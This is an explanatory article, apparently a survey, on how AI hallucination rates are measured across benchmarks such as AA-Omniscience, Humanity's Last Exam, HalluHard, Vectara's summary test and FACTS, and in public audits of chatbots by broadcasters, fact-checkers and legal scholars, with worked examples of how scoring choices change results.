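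Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, and Jackson and colleagues class it among the models with "lower knowledge and higher reliability". But it gave more wrong answers than right ones, and its answers were right no more often than GPT-5's. Its hallucination rate was low because it abstained on most of the many questions it couldn't answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest such models for systems that pass unanswered questions to a search tool. Someone who has only the model's answers would have done better with Claude 4.1 Opus.

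Larger models tended to be more accurate but did not reliably have better net scores. Among models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score because it guessed less (its hallucination rate was 51%). Jackson and colleagues put Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 first in business, and Grok 4 first in health and in the sciences. Their recommendation to choose a model by field is sensible where the gap is large, but each field has only about a thousand questions on average, so chance could explain a lead of two or three points.

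### Why most scores fell in version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, and 600 that it had published, because developers could have trained on those. It also corrected ambiguous or faulty questions and added new ones. Most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed.

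For example, a model might get 4,200 of 6,000 questions right, get 1,080 wrong and abstain on 720, which gives it an accuracy of 70% and a net score of 52. If 2,000 easy questions that it answered correctly are then removed, it has 2,200 right answers out of 4,000, so its accuracy falls to 55% and its net score to 28. Its hallucination rate is 60% both times, because that rate covers only the questions it did not get right. The new and corrected questions in the revision, however, could have moved the hallucination rate in either direction. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

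The firm has published some of the new questions too. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points, according to Artificial Analysis. The public questions are therefore a fair sample of the whole test. This comparison can't show whether future models will gain from training on the public questions, but repeating it later could.

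### The leaders in December 2026

The two most accurate models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have hallucination rates of about 57% and 59%, as stated at the start. Artificial Analysis puts the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. The firm's October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 50%. All these figures are for the models' maximum effort settings, which let them reason longest before answering.

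The differences among these four models are small for a test of this size. Fable 5.2 missed only about 630 of the 3,000 questions, so the choice of questions gives its hallucination rate a margin of error of about four percentage points, before any rounding. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could easily swap ranks on another set of questions. The gap between either of them and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which both have rates of 4% at some settings, is too large to be due to chance.

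A model with a very low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. If the small LFM3-1.7B answered 5 of 100 questions correctly, its rate of 8% on the other 95 would mean seven or eight wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests that it uses to rank models. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Kalai and colleagues wanted headline measures like this to penalize errors, but this formula can lower a strong model's score when the model improves, because its hallucination rate can rise. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, roughly like Fable 5.2, has a hallucination rate of 57%. If it learns the answer to one question on which it used to abstain, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate rises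 to 60%. The accuracy part gains 0.10 points and the other part loses 0.14, so its index score falls slightly. Using the wrong-answer share instead of the hallucination rate would avoid this.

### How reasoning effort changes the rate

Developers let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers, and Artificial Analysis lists each setting separately. For Fable 5.2, the setting makes little difference to guessing. At high, extra-high and maximum effort, its accuracy was 77%, 78% and 79%, and its net scores were 64, 65 and 67. These figures imply hallucination rates of about 57%, 59% and 57%, differences that rounding could easily explain.

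Gemini 4 Carbon's rate changed much more, from 11% at high effort in the October article to 4% at medium effort on the current leaderboard. If both figures are for version 1.1, more reasoning made the model nearly three times as likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't give a right one.

Carbon almost certainly gave more wrong answers when it reasoned longer. Its hallucination rate could also have risen with the number of errors unchanged, if more reasoning had turned abstentions into right answers, but that would have required an implausibly large gain in accuracy. Only Fable 5.2 scores above 77% for accuracy, so at high effort Carbon must have failed on at least 23 questions in a hundred and answered at least 2.5 of them wrongly. If it had also made 2.5 errors at medium effort, where its rate was 4%, it would have failed on about 63 questions. Its accuracy would then have risen by 40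 points between the two settings, or by about 30 with the most favorable rounding. The comparable figure for Fable 5.2 is two points across three settings. A hallucination rate is therefore incomplete without an effort setting, and one model's response to extra effort is a poor guide to another's.

### Stated confidence in Humanity's Last Exam

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam are asked to state their confidence rather than invited to abstain. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, present the exam as a response to older tests on which models were scoring over 90%. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The official prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A grader model checks the answer and records the confidence, entering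 100% if the tested model didn't give one.

The exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. The calculation uses bands of similar confidence, as described earlier, but squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight. The result can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. For example, a model that averages 90% confidence and gets 10% of the questions right has a calibration error of at least 80 percentage points, however its confidence varies between questions.

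Part of such an error can come from how the organizers chose the questions. They tried each one on leading AI models and rejected it if a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). For example, a model that answers 1,000 candidate questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right is perfectly calibrated. If the organizers reject those 800 questions and keep the other 200, the model has 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on the remaining questions, a calibration error of 80 points. The whole error comes from the selection of questions, because the model's answers and confidence have not changed.

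The effect is weaker for models that played no part in the screening, including all of today's leading models, but it persists if the same questions also mislead new models. A high calibration error on this exam shows that a model doesn't recognize when a question is unusually hard, which is a weakness, but the model's confidence may be less misleading on unscreened questions.

Artificial Analysis now runs a cleaned-up version of HLE, called HLE-Diamond, with 500 knowledge questions and 500 reasoning questions. The firm still prompts models for a confidence level but publishes only their accuracy, so a wrong answer given with 5% confidence scores the same as one given with 95%.

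### Easy questions in Humanity's First Exam

*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind test on November 24 that takes the opposite approach to difficulty, with 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the testers give each prompt to a model several times.

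*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's best performance with its consistency. The pass@4 measure gives credit if at least one of four attempts succeeds, while pass⁴ gives credit only if all four do. The "family" versions of these measures also include the variants of each question, so a model can't earn full credit for consistency if it solves one wording but fails on another.

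The top five of 18 models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single attempts and had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass⁴ averaged only 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first for consistency with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

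Some of this gap is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 98% chance of success on each attempt will succeed four times in a row only 92% of the time. The 100% for pass@4 is more informative. It shows that the leading models could solve every family but sometimes didn't, whereas models that lacked some ability altogether would have failed every attempt at some family. A user who asks again may therefore well discover an error. AA-Omniscience runs each question only once, so it can't distinguish errors a model makes consistently from those it makes occasionally.

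Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less on them than on tasks with text and symbols. The exam therefore measures how often models misread pictures more than how often they invent facts, so GPT-6.2 Astra can have the top score on it and still have a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

These easy questions are not a random sample either. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if reviewers judged that a failure would look absurd. Because of this selection, the best model's failure rate on easy questions in general should be lower than the "roughly one in thirteen easy questions" that Rojas concludes it still fails on repeated tries. Rojas's figure is also for families of questions, not individual questions.

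### From a test score to everyday errors

With a hallucination rate of 57%, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of AA-Omniscience's questions incorrectly. If a user's questions are easier and the model gets 97% of them right, it would answer fewer than 2% incorrectly at the same hallucination rate.

However, the hallucination rate may change depending on which everyday questions the model fails to answer correctly. It might abstain on obscure dates because its confidence is low, but confidently give a wrong answer every time a question concerns a popular myth. A tester would have to measure both accuracy and the hallucination rate on the kinds of questions people actually ask.

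A model's score on difficult questions also can't show how often it makes errors in everyday use. Suppose a model gets 2% of ordinary questions wrong, and a tester applies SimpleQA's rule, keeping only the questions that the model gets wrong at least once in four attempts. If the errors are random, with a 2% chance on every question, the tester keeps about 8% of the questions, and the model will get 2% of those wrong on the test. If the model instead always gets the same 2% of questions wrong and all the others right, the tester keeps only that 2%, and the model will get them all wrong. The same everyday error rate can therefore produce a test error rate anywhere between 2% and 100%, depending on how concentrated the errors are in particular questions.

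Test conditions also differ from ordinary use in ways that can raise or lower the error rate. Many products let the model search the web, which should help with obscure facts. But users rarely include an instruction, like the one in the AA-Omniscience prompt, that no answer is better than a wrong one. Leaving it out may lead to more errors, since instructions can change how often a model abstains. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when prompted to guess.

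Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model gets the same questions and instructions. A gap like the one between Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is strong evidence that the two behave differently when they lack a fact, at least when they are invited to abstain. It is less certain that this difference carries over to ordinary replies, which may contain dozens of facts to check instead of the one in a test reply. If a model names the right court case but invents the judge, a grader checking only the name of the case will mark the answer correct.

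## Tests that check long answers claim by claim

Tests of long answers have to check each statement separately to catch errors like the invented judge. Researchers usually have a language model split the answer into claims and look for evidence on each one. The resulting percentage depends on where the model divides the text, what evidence it finds, and whether the testers count wrong claims or answers with at least one wrong claim.

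### Scoring an invented biography

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary engineer: "Ilona Varga was born in Szeged in 1921 and studied engineering in Vienna. She designed two bridges over the Tisza, and the more beautiful one opened in 1958."

The grader splits the text into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with "Ilona Varga". It drops the opinion about beauty, because no source could prove or disprove it, and searches for evidence on the rest.

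| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Varga was born in Szeged | An encyclopedia agrees | Supported |
| Varga was born in 1921 | The encyclopedia gives 1912 | Contradicted |
| Varga studied engineering | The encyclopedia agrees | Supported |
| Varga studied in Vienna | No source names the city | No evidence |
| Varga designed two bridges over the Tisza | An engineering history agrees | Supported |
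| One of the bridges opened in 1958 | The history agrees | Supported |

Four of the six claims have support, so the biography scores 67%. Of the other two, one is contradicted, and the claim that Varga studied in Vienna has no evidence but may well be true. The hallucination rate is 33% if both count as hallucinations and 17% if only the contradicted claim does.

The score also depends on how the grader splits the text. If it treats "born in Szeged in 1921" and "studied engineering in Vienna" each as a single claim, the biography has four claims, two of which fail. Its score falls to 50%, although the text and the evidence are the same.

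### FActScore, LongFact and SAFE

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied this procedure to biographies of real people. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. A true claim that Wikipedia omits lowers the score as much as a false one.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended this kind of test beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. Their grading system, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues, who introduce a harder test in *HALLUHARD* (2026), say that most research on long answers still uses SAFE.

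The older tests have become easy for models that can search the web. OpenAI charted hallucination rates for seven models, including several versions of GPT-5. Without browsing, the rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts, and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore. With browsing, which OpenAI charted for five of the models, no rate on either test was above 5.7%. Fan and colleagues note that LongFact's topics are well documented online, so low rates on it may not carry over to obscure subjects.

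### F1@K and the reward for saying little

A plain share of true claims favors short answers. A biography that consists only of "Ilona Varga was an engineer" scores 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called F1@K, which adds a target number of facts, *K*. If an answer has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, then

precision *P* = *S*/(*S* + *N*)

recall *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

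F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

with a score of 0 if *S* is 0. Precision is the plain share of supported claims, and recall is progress toward the target. The formula is their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either one is low.

| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | F1@K, *K* = 20 | F1@K, *K* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Short answer | 20 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
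| Long answer | 50 | 10 | 83% | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The short answer is better for a reader who wants 20 facts but worse for one who wants 50. The tester has to choose *K*, the number of facts the reader is assumed to want, and that choice can reverse a ranking, as can the error penalty a tester chooses for short questions.

F1@K also penalizes errors only lightly once an answer has reached the target. The long answer's ten unsupported claims lower its score by only 0.09 points. That may suit a student who wants an overview of a subject, but a patient reading about drug doses might be better off with the answer whose 20 claims are all correct.

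### Wrong claims and wrong answers

A small error rate per claim can produce a large one per answer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with 30 claims contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 18% with 10 claims, 45% with 30 and 87% with 100. One tester could therefore report a hallucination rate of 2% by counting claims, and another a rate of 45% by counting answers, for the same set of 30-claim answers. A developer who wants no more than 5% of those answers to contain an error needs an error rate of about 0.17% per claim.

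Errors are rarely independent, however. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get a whole biography wrong. In 100 answers of 30 claims each, a 2% error rate means 60 wrong claims. Those could all be in two answers or spread across 60. The claim-level error rate therefore isn't enough to calculate how many answers contain an error, so a tester who wants that figure too has to count those answers separately.

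Whether the claim-level or answer-level risk matters depends on how much of the answer the reader uses. For example, a reader who takes a single date from a long biography faces roughly the claim-level risk, but pasting the whole biography into a conference program carries the answer-level risk.

### Vectara's test of summaries

Vectara's test measures a summary's faithfulness to its source article. A model receives the article with instructions to summarize it using only what it contains, in no more than 20% of its length. Vectara's grader, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so it is an answer-level rate.

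The company replaced its original 1,000 articles in late 2025 because the leading models all had similarly high scores. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, on subjects including law, medicine and finance, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). About half are technically dense, such as one from an electronics manual that explains how a chip's pins determine the way it starts up.

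Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate at the launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model in most respects, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long or dense articles.

When a model declines to summarize an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the model's hallucination rate. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing the hardest articles. To guard against this, Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and its chart of the top 25 includes only models that summarized at least 95%. A model that refused 5% of the articles could still have avoided many of the errors it was most likely to make, which matters when the best rates are around 3%.

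Fan and colleagues object that tests like this partly measure how well a model follows instructions. A model that adds a true fact from memory breaks the instruction to use only the article, but it hasn't necessarily invented anything. This could be one reason some strong models do badly, although Vectara's published rates don't separate true additions from false ones. For a company that needs summaries of its own contracts, either kind of addition is a fault.

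### FACTS Grounding and the wider suite

Google's FACTS Grounding also supplies a document, but its requests vary more. Graders first disqualify any answer that doesn't address the request, so a model can't pass by being brief or evasive. They then pass an answer only if the document supports all of it.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, combined this test with three others. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the other three cover questions about images, short factual questions that models answer from memory, and questions that models must use a search tool to answer. The overall score is the average of the four. The launch results for four leading models, in percent, were as follows.

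| | Overall | Grounding | Images | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |

A newer model can become more factual but less faithful to a document it is given. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor at answering from memory and 20 points higher with search, but 5 points lower at staying within a supplied document (grounding). *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives a margin of error of about 2 points for each grounding score, so that drop is probably not due to chance.

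Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same overall average, but GPT-5 leads by 14 points with search and trails by 7 when answering from memory. Someone choosing a model for a search product would learn more from the search score than from the average.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google built the suite and has the top score on it. The article credits Google with keeping some questions private, documenting its methods and accepting other companies' models, but calls for independent replication. Google has no clear lead on grounding, where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are effectively tied.

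### One model, four error rates

Gemini 3 Pro took both of these tests and two of the question tests described earlier, with very different results.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Summaries that the grader flagged, out of all summaries | 13.6% |
| SimpleQA, no rubric | Wrong answers, out of all questions | 28% |
| FACTS Grounding | Answers that failed, out of all answers | 31% |
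| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 88% |

Vectara gives the model all the facts it needs, unlike the two question tests, which provide none. The denominators also differ, because AA-Omniscience leaves out correct replies. If Vectara did the same and included only the summaries that were not fully faithful in its denominator, every model would have a rate of 100%.

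The tests also count errors in different units. A SimpleQA reply contains one fact to check, while a summary may contain 20. If Gemini 3 Pro's summaries averaged 20 claims and its errors were independent, at least one error in 13.6% of summaries would correspond to errors in only about 0.7% of claims. A company that advertises a hallucination rate of a few percent on summaries has therefore not shown that its model answers only a few percent of factual questions incorrectly.

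### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because search had made many other tests too easy. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the maximum possible because 3% of the questions are faulty. In HalluHard, models must give long answers on specialized subjects and cite their sources, and each conversation continues for three turns.

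The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. Half of the research questions draw on papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half on papers with more than 1,000. After each of the first two answers, a language model playing the user writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far.

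The citations let the grader look for two kinds of failure. In a reference failure, the cited source doesn't exist or the citation gets its details wrong. In a content failure, the source doesn't fully support the claim. For example, one answer cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A grader that only confirmed the paper's existence would have accepted the claim.

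To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the three fields that require citations and checked up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field. In programming, they used all 200 conversations and marked a whole reply as hallucinated if it contained any invented package, function or installation command. The table gives the hallucination rates, in percent, of the two models they tested both with and without web search.

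| | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The averages combine claim-level rates in three fields with an answer-level rate in programming. Excluding programming, search lowered Opus 4.5's average from 71% to 31% and GPT-5.2's from 61% to 46%. GPT-5.2's rate in law and Opus 4.5's in programming rose slightly with search, but by amounts small enough to be chance. Both models date from late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger ones since, so these rates aren't estimates for today's best models.

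An average rate of 30% also doesn't mean that 30% of what Opus 4.5 wrote was false, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if the citation has the wrong year or the source supports only part of the claim. The test doesn't check claims without a citation, so a model could lower its rate by citing sources only for its safest claims, although the prompt tells it to cite a source for every factual claim.

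Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per answer reduces the advantage of saying little. This gives short and long answers equal weight, but five claims drawn at random have, on average, the same error rate as the whole answer. A model that made only five safe claims per answer would still score very well, because HalluHard, unlike F1@K, sets no target for the number of correct claims.

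### What search fixed

On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a reference failure from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2.

Unsupported content was harder to remove. With search, the share of correctly cited claims that their sources did not support fell from about 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5, but only from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2. These shares are calculated from the published rates.

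The type of source may explain much of the difference between the two models. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many of those papers are PDFs that the models couldn't open from their search results, so GPT-5.2 may have described papers after seeing little more than their titles and abstracts. The test gives no extra credit for choosing a more authoritative source, so citing an encyclopedia can be the better strategy.

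### Longer conversations and longer reasoning

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own mistakes, since between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared later. Most did not, so repetition may explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model playing the user had instructions to make them specific. Rates fell in programming, where later questions tended to narrow from building a program to fixing one function.

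More reasoning had mixed effects. In law, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% at high effort, but it was higher at medium effort than at low. Opus 4.5's rate fell only slightly, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high. Its answers contained more claims at high effort, and the testers checked 1,454 of them instead of 1,184, so the number of hallucinated claims in the sample rose from about 550 to 650.

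Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to test when they abstain. Some questions were about obscure but real artworks and papers, and others were about things that don't exist. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure ones. One plausible reason is that the training data contains traces of an obscure paper, enough to prompt a guess, but nothing about an invented one. Testing only with invented names could therefore overstate how reliably a model abstains when it lacks the information to answer.

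### How well graders agree with people

Checking long answers by hand is slow. Two graduate students needed about 10 hours to check about 120 claims in 10 of HalluHard's answers to research questions. Fan and colleagues then compared the results of three automatic graders with the labels the students settled on.

| | Agreement on whether the reference is correct | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
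|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's grader came closest to the students on content, but it led the OpenAI model by only about four claims, too few to show that it is the better grader. It costs about a third as much to run. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a person agreed with the grader on 94% of references and 86% of content. The grader is also an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, and it wrote the research and medical questions. A grader from another company would therefore be a useful check on the comparison between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

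Wei and colleagues found that SAFE's ratings matched those of paid annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When they examined 100 of the disagreements themselves, they judged SAFE correct in 76. If all the matching ratings were correct, SAFE was wrong on only about 7% of claims, even though it differed from the annotators on 28%.

Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, avoided uncertain labels by asking 29 models about his own life. He also tested whether language models could identify the false statements. The best had an F1 score of 0.93. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged statements that were false and the share of false statements that were flagged. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single biography whose facts were known in advance.

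### Missing evidence and disputed claims

Graders often make mistakes because they can't find the evidence. SAFE, for example, reads only the snippets on a search results page. It rejected a correct claim about a review of particle physics because no snippet mentioned the relevant process, while HalluHard's grader found the passage in the full text. Missing evidence accounted for about half of the cases in which HalluHard's grader judged content correctly and SAFE did not.

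Access to full texts doesn't entirely solve the problem. HalluHard's grader keeps only the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and could discard the one that matters. In one legal case, it found the court's opinion online but couldn't confirm the page numbers in the citation, so it wrongly recorded a reference failure. If a page won't load, the grader is instructed to treat the claim as unverifiable, not as a hallucination. This avoids penalizing a model for citing a page that has since moved, but an invented web address produces the same error message and so can also escape being counted as a hallucination.

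Other disputes are about how closely a claim must match its source. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the idea that teachers should guide struggling students with questions, and added some sample questions about physics. HalluHard's grader rejected the claim because the questions aren't in the book. The OpenAI grader accepted it because the questions fit her advice, and the two students judging the claims agreed. On other claims the two disagreed, because one wanted the source's own terms and the other accepted a paraphrase.

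Strict grading raises the reported error rate more when claims are long. HalluHard's grader rejects a claim if any part of it lacks support. If a claim has three parts, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, it will fail about 27% of the time. A grader that split it into three claims would report an error rate of 10%.

Grader errors distort low hallucination rates most. Suppose a grader misjudges 12% of correct claims and 12% of hallucinated ones. If the true hallucination rate is 30%, the measured rate will be about 35%, but if the true rate is 5%, the measured rate will be about 16%. These errors also make models look more alike, since a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.6.

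Vectara's grader flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged many faithful ones. But the rate doesn't show how many errors the grader missed, and Vectara's announcement of the new test reports no comparison with human markers. Vectara sells the grader, along with a tool for correcting hallucinations. Someone would have to read a sample of the summaries that passed to find out how much the 3.3% rate understates the problem.

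## Audits of AI systems in public use

Journalists, fact-checkers and legal scholars have audited chatbots by grading their answers by hand. These audits test each product as the public gets it, with its own search tool, default settings and updates. Reported failure rates range from about 5% of answers to more than half. Much of this variation comes from which questions the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure.

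### News answers from four assistants

In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. According to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the questions came from real audiences and included "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The broadcasters worked in 14 languages, and each asked the assistants to use its own journalism where possible.

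Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialization (adding a point of view that the cited source doesn't contain). For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A significant issue is one that could materially mislead the user, according to the toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside the report.

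The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). These figures add up to more than 45% because some answers had more than one kind of issue. More than half of the answers with a significant issue (25% of all answers) had none involving accuracy, so the 45% is not a rate of false answers.

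| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34% instead of 45%. The four assistants had similar rates of inaccuracy, from 18% to 22%, but Gemini came last because its sources were more often missing or mistaken.

Many of the accuracy problems involved old information. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. In response to a question about bird flu, Copilot described a vaccine trial as under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Answers about fast-moving and contested stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing, the journalists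 found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The journalists knew the stories well, which helped them notice distinctions that a grader model could miss. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". But the broadcasters were judging how AI companies used their work while asking, in the same report, for more control over that use, so they had some incentive to mark sourcing strictly. The prompts also requested one outlet's journalism by name, which few ordinary users do and which gave the assistants an extra way to fail.

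The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop is too large to attribute to chance, but the fall in accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, so if paid versions are better, the comparison understates the improvement.

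Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 2025 figures in July 2026, when it reported the EBU's demand that AI companies answer for the accuracy of AI-generated news. At the time of the study, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o and Gemini's was 2.5 Flash. Both are now several generations old, so the 45% figure applies to mid-2025 products.

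### The same questions every day for ten weeks

The broadcasters gathered their answers within a few weeks, so their study can't show whether an assistant would have answered differently a month later. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for such changes by asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. It tested five chatbots, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. They were apparently Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the chatbots listed in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, TRT Haber's October report on a test of five chatbots.

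Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* explains that the questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff wrote benchmark answers and marked the chatbots' replies by hand on five criteria:

- factuality, which includes avoiding hallucination and representing the evidence correctly
- transparency, such as citing good sources and admitting uncertainty
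- timeliness
- consistency, both over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation

Full Fact found that many answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented an old policy or figure as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. There were also clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

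Repeating a test daily can catch errors that a single test would probably miss. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong answer about voter ID on one day in ten, at random. An auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing no error, while one who asks every day for 70 days has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing none. The dates of the errors also help explain them. Random variation scatters wrong answers across the 70 days, whereas an update to the product, or to a web page it uses, tends to start or end a run of them. If the errors begin on the day a policy changes, the chatbot is probably relying on old information.

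Repeating the same questions doesn't make a test broader. A chatbot that gets one question wrong every day for ten weeks gives 70 wrong answers but reveals only one gap in its knowledge. In a test of 22 questions, that gap accounts for about 4.5% of the test, and a different 22 questions might have revealed no gaps or several.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell AI to professionals make stronger promises than the makers of free chatbots. LexisNexis, for instance, advertised linked legal citations that were "hallucination-free". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims in the Stanford-led study *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put just over 200 legal questions to three research tools in 2024 and marked the answers by hand.

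An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and cited valid support. It counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals, and answers with no supporting citation, counted as incomplete.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | 17% |

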